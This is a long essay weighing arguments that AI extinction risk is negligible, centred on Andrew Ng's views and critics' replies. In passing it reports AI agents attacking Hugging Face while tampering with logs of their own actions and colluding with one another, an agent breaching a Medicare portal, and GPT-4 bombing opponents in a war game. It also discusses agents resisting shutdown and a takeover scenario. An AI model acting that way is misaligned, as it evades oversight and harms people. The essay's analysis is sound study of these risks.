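Much depends on how detailed an account of the risk skeptics should demand, which is a difficult question. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be nearly certain of losing without being able to name a single move that will beat him. Likewise, if an AI system were far more capable than people and worked against them, they might be unable to say in advance how they would lose. The comparison assumes both the capability and the hostility, so skeptics can fairly ask how each would come about, though it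 is less fair to ask for the exact weapon.

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, so anyone who meets Ng's demand for a specific scenario must defend a less probable one. Two months later, he showed the Senate how small such a probability can be.

### Asking GPT-4 to end the world

Before then, Ng had tried an experiment, which he described in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023), a letter from the week after the Senate forum. Developers can give GPT-4 functions, which are actions the model can choose to trigger in other software. Ng gave it one that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans are the biggest cause of them.

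Ng was testing the old worry that an AI system would pursue a badly specified goal with no regard for what its user obviously meant. He said he tried numerous times with different prompts, but GPT-4 never called the function and chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng concluded that today's models default to obeying the law and avoiding harm, and that the chance of a misaligned AI wiping people out by accident "seems vanishingly small".

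The result is evidence against the crudest version of the worry. Some early writers on the subject imagined a machine with enormous practical ability and no common sense. GPT-4 was not like that. It interpreted a request for lower emissions as coming from someone who wants people to survive and benefit.

Ng's test can't support the conclusion he drew about extinction. One reason is that he did not say how many attempts he made, which matters when the question is about rare events. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After fifty tries without a failure, the failure rate could still be 6%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take around 3,000 tries, and people use a popular model far more than 3,000 times every minute.

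The harmful option in Ng's test was also obvious. Any model with ordinary safety training should refuse to start a nuclear war, but alignment researchers worry more about harm that looks like a sensible step toward a goal, such as acquiring extra computing power or hiding a mistake. A system with dangerous aims would also have good reason to pass the test, especially if it could work out that a chatbot wouldn't be connected to real nuclear missiles. Ng tested GPT-4 on a case with a clear right answer, but his estimate concerned much more capable systems over the next hundred years.

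A model's behavior also depends on the setting. In *AI chatbots are worryingly enthusiastic about nuclear war*, Waite (2024) reported on a study in which language models played the leaders of rival countries in a war game. GPT-4 wrote that it just wanted peace in the world, then bombed its opponents. The study partly supports Ng, because it used a raw version of GPT-4 without the safety training that the version Ng used had, and that training evidently makes a large difference. But people's safety then depends on the training continuing to work, and the two sides disagree about whether it will.

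### One in 10 million

Ng gave his fullest response in December 2023, at a closed-door Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". He told the senators in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* that he had spoken with many of the leading voices on catastrophic risk and still did not understand the case for extinction. He wrote, "I don't see any plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction".

He then proposed that people estimate such risks by listing the steps that would have to happen for a disaster to occur, giving each a probability and multiplying them together. He worked through one example, in which an AI system "takes over" within the next 100 years.

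| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, deliberately or by accident | less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading AI systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm or stop it | less than 1 in 100 |
| The rogue system gains the ability to kill every human | less than 1 in 100 |
| All three | 1 in 10 million |

At that rate, he added, this cause would be expected to finish off humanity about once in a billion years.

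Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, gives the figure as Ng's odds of AI causing human extinction, but it covers only one scenario and leaves out others, such as a terrorist making a bioweapon with AI's help. Ng also called the calculation hypothetical, said he had made debatable assumptions and asked for more rigorous study. But he stood by his conclusion that the risk of this scenario is "vanishingly small".

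Ng's estimate is unusually low even among skeptics. When 11 skeptics debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023, their lowest final estimate was 0.0001%, or one in a million, which is ten times Ng's figure. Their median was 0.12%, or 12,000 times his. The comparison is rough because their question covered a somewhat shorter period but also counted the collapse of civilization. Hinton's estimate of 10% is a million times Ng's.

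Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened, but Ng's don't seem to. At the second step, for example, if one company's system goes wrong because of a flaw in how everyone trains AI, the other companies' systems are likely to have the flaw too and may not raise an alarm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all came from OpenAI, so the incident doesn't show whether a rival's AI would have reported them, but it does show that many AI agents can go along with one another.

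The third step has a similar problem. By this point in the story, the rogue system has got past every other leading AI system, so it is probably exceptionally capable. Its chance of finding a way to kill people must therefore be higher than that of an AI picked at random.

Changing only those two estimates to 50% raises the result from one in 10 million to one in 4,000. If the first step is also 10% rather than 0.1%, the result is 2.5%. Nobody has data that would settle any of these estimates. The calculation clearly shows where Ng's confidence lies, and most of the dispute is over the first step.

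Ng supported that first estimate with evidence about the AI of 2023. He cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had written that existing models are very good at avoiding accidental harm. But his estimate covers every leading system built over the next 100 years.

A very low estimate also has to include the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose Ng is 99% sure of his reasoning, and that if it's wrong, the risk is only 1%. The overall risk is then at least 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, which is a thousand times his estimate of one in 10 million. To justify his estimate, he would need to be almost perfectly certain of an argument he calls debatable.

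To explain why so many scientists give higher numbers, Ng quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people asked about the chance of a tsunami picture one and so overestimate it. This probably affects some survey answers. But Ng's explanation applies only if the scientists' estimates are too high, so it doesn't help to show that they are.

Ng's statement ends with a request that someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would also support, which brings him closer to the worried researchers than his opening suggests. He asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to describe realistic scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and estimate the probability of each.

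### The danger he takes more seriously

Ng's dismissal is mostly about AI acting on its own. In the letter about his GPT-4 test, he wrote that the main doomsday risk deserving more study is the deliberate use of AI to do harm by a person, terrorist group or country, for example with a biological weapon.

He still thought the danger was limited, and used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why. If a tool speeds up a step that takes 10% of the effort, at least 90% of the effort remains, however good the tool is. A would-be attacker with instructions from a chatbot would still have to do the laboratory work, the manufacturing and the release.

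The rule is correct, but it is reassuring only if AI helps with just a few of the steps. If AI could also troubleshoot failed experiments and order supplies, the 90% would shrink. Ng allowed for this, and suggested that drug companies would provide an early warning, because they have far more resources than terrorists and should be producing cheap new cures well before anyone can create new plagues. He also wanted companies that make biological organisms to order to check their customers more strictly, and said that developers should leave hard-to-get dangerous knowledge out of training data if models turn out to reveal it.

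Ng's position is less sweeping than headlines suggest. He thinks extinction through loss of control is close to impossible, and that mass killing by people using AI is unlikely but worth guarding against.

### Who gains from the fear

Since late 2023 Ng has increasingly argued about why people issue warnings. His best-known version appeared in an interview with *The Australian Financial Review* that October. As SiliconANGLE reports, he said that some big technology firms "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so are creating fear of extinction. The argument goes like this:

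1. Companies that have spent billions on closed models lose customers to open ones, which anyone can download and run free of charge.
2. Frightened lawmakers may require licenses or heavy reporting for AI models, which big companies can afford and small rivals can't.
3. So big companies have a financial interest in spreading fear, and some are doing it.
4. So the public should discount the warnings.

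Ng told the senators that other people profit as well, since nonprofits raise money to fight "phantoms they conjured" and individuals who warn loudly get attention and speaking fees. He granted in both 2023 texts that some or many of the people who worry are sincere.

Hinton replied on Twitter within days that Ng's theory did not fit the fact that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he later said that he left for several reasons, one being that he was 75 and planned to retire anyway. This makes his departure less of a sacrifice, but he still began to warn people loudly only once he had no employer whose market share the warnings could protect. Hinton's reply does overstate Ng's claim, though. Ng accused some large companies, and Hinton's honesty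 is not evidence that those companies are honest.

Other evidence counts against the idea that companies invented the fear. The fear is older than the businesses that are supposed to profit from it. Ng recalled in his June 2023 letter that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had raised the alarm about ten years before, and his own Mars remark came months before OpenAI was founded. Most of the thousands of researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys had no closed model to protect, and their median estimates of the risk were still 5% or 10%. The researcher whose resignation started the wave of warnings in September 2026 gave up shares in the company he was warning about.

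The narrower claim, that companies use a fear they didn't invent, is much more plausible. OpenAI's record is mixed evidence for it. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, but in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for serious harms.

Ng and Hinton argued about this in August 2026, on a panel in Las Vegas with the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, quotes Ng saying that the labs want to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models", which anyone can download. Hinton answered that all industries would like to avoid regulation, and gave tobacco as an example. He compared regulation to a steering wheel and said AI companies have spent heavily to persuade people that it is a brake.

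Both men distrust the companies, but they accuse them of opposite things. They could both be right, since a company can welcome rules that burden its competitors and fight rules that would bind it. How legislators write a law determines which companies it burdens. Musk made this point in reply to Ng in 2023, when he said the risk comes from giant computer clusters costing billions of dollars, not from "some startup in a garage". SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train or passed a similar threshold for computing power.

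Ng rejects thresholds of this kind. In his Senate statement he compared them to regulating electric motors by horsepower, even though a small motor can go into a dangerous medical device and a large one into a family car. He wants governments to regulate what people do with AI, most strictly where a product reaches many users. This approach works well for harms that come from a particular use. But it assumes that an AI model, like a motor, has no tendency to do anything until someone builds it into a product, and people who fear loss of control reject that assumption.

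### What a motive can and cannot prove

Even if every AI company were exaggerating the danger for profit, AI could still be dangerous, just as fire is dangerous even though fire alarm makers profit from the fear of it. Knowing a speaker's motives can help people decide how much to trust the speaker, but it can't settle whether the danger is real.

Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5%. She then hears senior people at AI companies say they are frightened, and judges that they would be three times as likely to say so if the danger were real. Her estimate should rise to about 14%. If Ng then persuades her that they would say it either way, for business reasons, the warnings are no longer evidence and she should go back to 5%, but his argument gives her no reason to go lower. To get to one in 10 million, she would need the arguments about mechanism and control.

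Ng conceded much of this himself. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch on 30 October 2024, he listed more incentives, such as impressing investors with a product powerful enough to destroy the world, or selling services that help companies comply with new safety laws. But he added that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that "arguments based on substantive issues ultimately carry the most weight".

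Ng writes in the letter that he has watched people make mild statements about danger, receive praise and become more alarmist. He thinks that after a few steps they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said. This surely happens to some people, but it could just as easily happen to someone who has spent years telling large audiences that there is nothing to fear.

Both sides also have financial interests. By September 2026 the public argument had split largely along commercial lines. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, found that the main Western developers of closed models favored a slowdown, while supporters of open-weight models were far less keen. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday and that the people warning of one must have ulterior reasons, according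 to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) argued in November that the American labs are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial lead. The timing is a good reason to read the labs' legislative proposals with care. But Ng has interests too, which he partly acknowledges. In 2024 he described himself as strongly in favor of open source, and when he wrote in 2023 that extinction talk was scaring high-school students away from AI, his evidence came from courses designed by a company in AI Fund's portfolio. Such interests aren't enough to dismiss a view, since nearly everyone in both camps has them.

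Ng returned to the subject on Bloomberg TV on 17 September 2026, nine days after the resignation at Anthropic, calling warnings of existential risk "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the AI boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. Constantin, who covered the interview, wrote that her outlet's reporting had found imitation rather than coordination behind the wave of posts. She added that the European Union's AI Act already lists loss of control among the risks of the most powerful models, alongside the engineering risks Ng prefers to discuss. Its inclusion shows that lawmakers considered the danger worth naming, but doesn't establish that it is real.

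### Safer with every accident

In October 2026 Ng discussed the Hugging Face attack on *The Economist*'s podcast *Inside Tech*. According to *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT en Español, he called the attack an engineering problem to solve and not a sign of approaching catastrophe. He compared AI to commercial aviation, which became safe as engineers learned from what went wrong. On this view, each problem developers find makes AI safer.

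This is the most substantial of his arguments because it gives a reason to expect control to keep up with capability. Engineers find and fix faults as people use a technology, and the fixes add up. AI already has a record of such improvement. Ng noted in 2023 that an innocent user was much less likely to get toxic or dangerous output than a year earlier. The result of his GPT-4 test, despite the test's limits, was also what gradual improvement would predict.

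For the argument to cover extinction, though, people have to survive the failures they learn from. Aviation improved because other people could investigate crashes that killed hundreds. Engineers can learn from an attack on one company in the same way, but not from a permanent loss of control. They also have to be able to see what went wrong. Crash investigators can trust a flight recorder because the aircraft won't alter it, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

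Aviation also had decades to improve, and aircraft did not design their own successors. Ng seems to expect AI to have decades too. At the Las Vegas panel he said that people know far more about their own work and surroundings than AI does, and that he saw no plausible path for it to close this gap "for many decades". If he is right, engineers will probably have many chances to learn from small failures. If AI companies automate their own research within a few years, as Paul Christiano and others think possible, a fix that works on one generation of models may be out of date before anyone has tested it on the next. Ng's timeline looks like a better crux for him than the question he and Hinton chose in 2023, since a large part of his confidence rests on it and people will be able to check it.

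The comparison with aviation also fits awkwardly with his views on regulation, because regulation helped make airlines safe. Regulators must approve each type of airliner before it can carry passengers, and they investigate accidents independently of the manufacturer. They also certify engines separately from the aircraft that use them, and Ng told the Senate that a similar approach to AI would be senseless.

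## What other reasons do researchers give for rejecting the risk, and how are they answered?

Ng mostly asks how AI could kill everyone and who profits from saying that it will. Other critics of the extinction warnings have different reasons. Some think AI will never turn on people, and some think any danger is decades away. Others want governments to deal with fraud and deepfakes first, whatever the chance of extinction.

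| Argument | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| Intelligence is not a single quantity and brings no drive to dominate | The risk that AI turns on people by itself |
| AI will spread slowly, and people can govern it like earlier technologies | That the danger is near |
| Nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone by 2030 | That the danger is near |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | That the risk should have priority |
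| The probabilities have no basis in data | That anyone knows how large the risk is |

Only the first argument would by itself justify a long-run estimate close to zero. Someone can accept the other four and still believe that AI could one day kill everyone.

### Intelligence as a quantity

Steven Pinker has doubted AI doom in print since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, tired of Pinker's posts about it, challenged him on X to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. He maintained that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", and his first example was an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

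Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and ends in omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it needs knowledge about the world that it can get only by observing and experimenting. If he is right, even a brilliant system could not work out the side effects of a new drug just by thinking about it.

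In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) gives an answer that doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below human level.

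Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022, GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023, Pinker doubted that chatbots would improve exponentially, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

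Alexander drew on Pinker's own field, psychology, to argue that intelligence is one thing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, which Pinker has defended in his writing. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. AI models show one too, since those that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in either.

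Alexander has the better argument in this part of the exchange, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments, which supporters of the extinction argument tend to pass over. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI will not stop at human level. Its examples are the board game Go, where AI went in a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best, and the prediction of protein structures. A program can play millions of Go games against itself because a computer can simulate the rules perfectly. Nobody can simulate a human body that way, and the programs that predict protein structures learned from decades of laboratory measurements. Progress may well be slower where knowledge has to come from the physical world.

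Slower progress would give people more time, but the argument for loss of control requires only that AI can outmaneuver people, not that it is omniscient. Armies have defeated weaker opponents throughout history without knowing everything. In computer security, at least, an AI system can also run most of its experiments on a computer.

### The drive to dominate

Pinker's other main argument is about motives. In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he ridiculed the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long made the same case, including in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. It goes like this:

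1. Humans want power because evolution favored ancestors who competed for status and resources.
2. AI systems did not evolve. Engineers decide what to train them to do.
3. Intelligence helps a system reach its goals but does not supply the goals.
4. So even a very intelligent system won't want to take over unless someone gives it that wish.

LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not through larger language models, so he disputes the timing as well as the danger. He has proposed building systems that plan toward objectives set by people, including mandatory safety rules.

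People who worry about AI accept the third premise and rely on it when they say that a superintelligence need not share human values. They reject the conclusion because of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Even if an agent doesn't lust for power and only aims to keep a website running, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because the agent can't look after the site once it is off. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* were surprised that Pinker had argued about the subject for years without showing any familiarity with this idea.

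The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because engineers choose which behavior to reward but can't directly choose the aims a model acquires as a result. LeCun's design would avoid this problem only if engineers could write the safety rules precisely enough and the system could not satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

The pseudonymous writer Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the concept is defined too vaguely to yield clear predictions, and that on the most charitable reading it poorly describes how real AI systems behave. Arepo, who disclaims expertise, thinks the AI safety community relies on it far too much when predicting a takeover, and groups it with other sweeping claims made before any evidence existed, few of which came true.

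This is a good criticism of anyone who infers a high probability of takeover from a definition. Most tasks have limits, and an assistant booking a flight has no use for vast resources. There is better support for a more modest version of the idea, that AI systems can try to hide what they do in pursuit of a task without having anything like human ambition. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, tried to tamper with records of their own actions. To learn how often this happens and whether training can prevent it, researchers have to study how particular systems behave, because they can't work it out from evolution or the logic of goals.

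Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He opened with *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI appears to be safely aligned, cures most diseases and ends poverty. In mid-2030 it decides people are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Pinker notes that this is more than a thought experiment for Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

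The story is easy to ridicule, as almost any detailed story about the future would be. But Alexander's estimate is the total probability of all the ways AI could kill everyone, so showing that one of them is far-fetched barely reduces it.

Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than the tone of their letters suggests. Pinker rejects predictions of doom, but he doesn't reject safety work. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, points out that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

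### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists whom Ng quoted to the Senate, have the most developed alternative to the idea of superintelligence. They set it out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

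1. A technology changes society in stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, some people begin to use the products, and organizations then rearrange their work around them.
2. Each stage has its own delays. A better model is not automatically a useful product, and a hospital has to check that the product is safe.
3. So AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the methods improve quickly.
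4. In that time people can find faults, write rules and stay in control.

Narayanan's slide presentation of the same ideas, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the stages, in order, with language models, AI code editors, individuals who use those editors to make simple apps, and software tailored to each user. The last stage can take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and the large gains came only after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

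This view leads Narayanan and Kapoor to favor resilience, which means making society better able to withstand many kinds of attacks and accidents. They are wary of restricting who may build powerful AI, partly because that would concentrate power in a few companies.

Progress in 2026 was much faster than most people expected, which might seem to refute them. Some of the most relevant evidence concerns AI's role in AI research. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's software. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that AI added about 0.8 years of progress at the earlier rate.

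Salvaggio is skeptical. METR described its estimate as very uncertain, and Anthropic, which had commissioned the work and was about to sell shares to the public, redacted the most useful evidence. These are good reasons not to rely on the exact figure. But even half the estimated effect would mean AI was noticeably speeding up its own development.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) can answer news of this kind because they forecast how fast AI will spread, not how fast models will improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they told readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model is no reason to abandon the view. The guide also stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. This position is consistent, but it leaves open what would prove it wrong. Rapid adoption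 would be the clearest test, and the thesis would have failed if hospitals, courts and armies handed most of their important decisions to AI within a few years. A fuller statement is due in 2027, in a book Narayanan and Kapoor planned to finish in late 2026.

Their argument is stronger when applied to the economy than to extinction. An AI company invents the methods, builds the product and is its own first customer, so little delays its use of a better model in AI research. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals that still rely on fax machines, doesn't slow that research. The attack on Hugging Face also came from models that were still being tested and that most people hadn't yet heard of.

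Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that AI in a laboratory would still have to act on the outside world to kill anyone, and that people can strengthen the outside world's defenses. Both sides therefore have a reason to support resilience. But their reply works only if the defenses would hold against a far more capable opponent, and the slow spread of electricity is no evidence that they would.

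*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critical response on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but people can be right about something they want to be true, so this argument has the same weakness as Ng's point about companies that profit from fear.

### Extinction by 2030

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, responded to Coxon's resignation within two days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. But he thinks AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. He also defended Coxon against personal attacks, and he finds it terrifying that people at AI companies keep building something they consider so dangerous.

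Marcus grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but he does not believe that they are trying to take over now or will be soon. Even if they were, he argues, someone would still have to explain how a motive and superior intelligence lead to the death of every person. He says he has never seen anyone in the doom camp do this with any sophistication. The best attempt he knows is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he finds its account of how AI would cause extinction unconvincing. He thinks such writers underestimate people and know almost nothing about how wars work.

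Some people who worry about AI share part of Marcus's doubt. In Christiano's 2023 estimates, most humans survive in half of AI takeovers. Killing everyone, including people in bunkers and remote places, would be harder than killing most people. Marcus therefore has a strong case against Coxon's four-year deadline, which leaves very little time for AI to become superintelligent, turn hostile and defeat everyone.

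His objection is weaker against longer deadlines, because he expects superintelligence himself. It also doesn't address disempowerment. AI systems that permanently controlled the world's governments and armies would not need to kill everyone, and many people would consider that outcome nearly as bad as extinction.

### Attention to present harms

Marcus also charges that a decade of warnings about doom has mainly made the AI companies richer and more powerful. He writes that each time someone screams that AI will kill everyone, investors put in billions more. Other critics complain more broadly that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

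The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this argument in 2023, and so has Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford. It became common again after Coxon's posts. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), listed fraud, child sexual abuse images, the copying of artists' work and political deepfakes as dangers that need laws now. He does not think the people issuing warnings are lying. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for real dangers whether or not anyone intends it. Albergotti, in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026), was more concerned about AI destabilizing the economy and society.

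Some critics go further and say that the fixation on superintelligence makes ordinary risks worse. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues this about an OpenAI agent that breached a Medicare portal. Ball makes the related point that talking about the model behind the Hugging Face attack as though it were a criminal lets OpenAI, which failed to secure it, off lightly. News reports said the model had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noted that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The engineers could have switched it off at any time had they been paying attention.

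Ball is right about the blame, but the episode is still relevant to loss of control, because a system that exploits every gap is more dangerous when the people running it are careless. People who fear extinction can also still blame companies, as the Center for AI Safety's campaign against Anthropic shows.

The second of Ball's articles, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026), argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. It quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She has a point, since knowing how to train a language model does not make someone an authority on war or government. Neither does knowing linguistics, Bender's own field. This is a reason to consult more kinds of expert, not to stop discussing extinction.

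*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps. Talk of extinction must have certain effects, such as more hype and investment, and those effects must pull effort away from present harms. The paper questions both steps. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in investment, and could have caused the rise in fear as well. More investment also need not mean less work on present harms, because companies have reason to care about harms that damage their brands.

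A stronger version of this objection is that AI companies raise the alarm on purpose to distract people. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. This is evidence against a plot, but the alarm could still distract people without anyone intending it to.

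### An experiment on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

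They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To make the texts differ only in content, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years and how large their impact would be.

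The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential threats differed from those of the control group.

| What participants rated | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
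| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows would show negative numbers. Only one result is negative. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The headlines clearly made people more worried about existential harm, but there is no consistent sign that they reduced concern about anything else. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

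Participants thought that existential and immediate harms would have about the same impact if they happened, which suggests that the ratings are a crude measure. Anyone seriously imagining the death of all humans would rate its impact higher than that of biased software.

The experiments also tested only part of the argument. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. They answered soon after reading a handful of headlines, whereas the public has been reading such stories for years. Critics like Bender and Ball are mainly concerned about journalists, legislators and research funders, whose time and money are limited. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators'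 attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have obscured documented harms.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. To test whether it diverts institutions from present risks, researchers would have to track budgets, staff and legislative time before and after a burst of alarm like that of September 2026.

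Even if extinction warnings crowd out other concerns, that isn't evidence that the warnings are false. Nor can the distraction argument establish which concerns deserve priority without some estimate of the extinction risk. Diverting attention from other problems might be well justified if the risk were 5%, and a terrible mistake if it were one in a billion.

### Probabilities without data

Many critics deny that anyone can have a well-founded view of how large the risk is. Ball says that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% seems to have been plucked out of thin air, "which is not how probabilities work". Pinker, quoted by Robbins, calls such figures "moods with decimal points". The 2023 adversarial collaboration gives some support to Pinker's criticism, since the participants who were worried about AI gave a much lower estimate of one risk when they spent longer thinking about it.

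Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, offers a more technical version. He starts from a formula that risk analysts use:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

For a flood, the hazard is the probability of high water, the exposure is the value of the houses in its path, and the vulnerability is the share of that value the water would destroy. For extinction, the exposure is everyone alive and all their descendants, the maximum possible. But the hazard is just "AI", which Benthall considers far too vague to have a probability. He also wonders what outcomes Samuel Marks of Anthropic could have meant by "similarly bad" to human extinction.

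More precise questions can fix the vagueness, and the Forecasting Research Institute's studies did specify outcomes and dates. The lack of data is harder to fix, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to estimate how often they cause human extinction.

The usual reply is that people have to decide what to do anyway, and that doing nothing is also a decision. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) bases his version on a rule from safety engineering: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

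Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, though they had no large statistical trials to prove it. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, but engineers later gave the physicist Richard Feynman an estimate of about one in 100.

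Price suggests that the risk limit for a technology that might kill everyone should be at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts very roughly at one serious accident in 10 million flights. Ng's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover within a century is also one in 10 million. Price thinks the burden of proof is heavier on those who want to disregard the risk, even if they are experts, because a mistake on their side would do much more harm.

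This reply has limits, but it is a good answer to anyone who says the risk should count as zero when there is no data, because zero is also an estimate.

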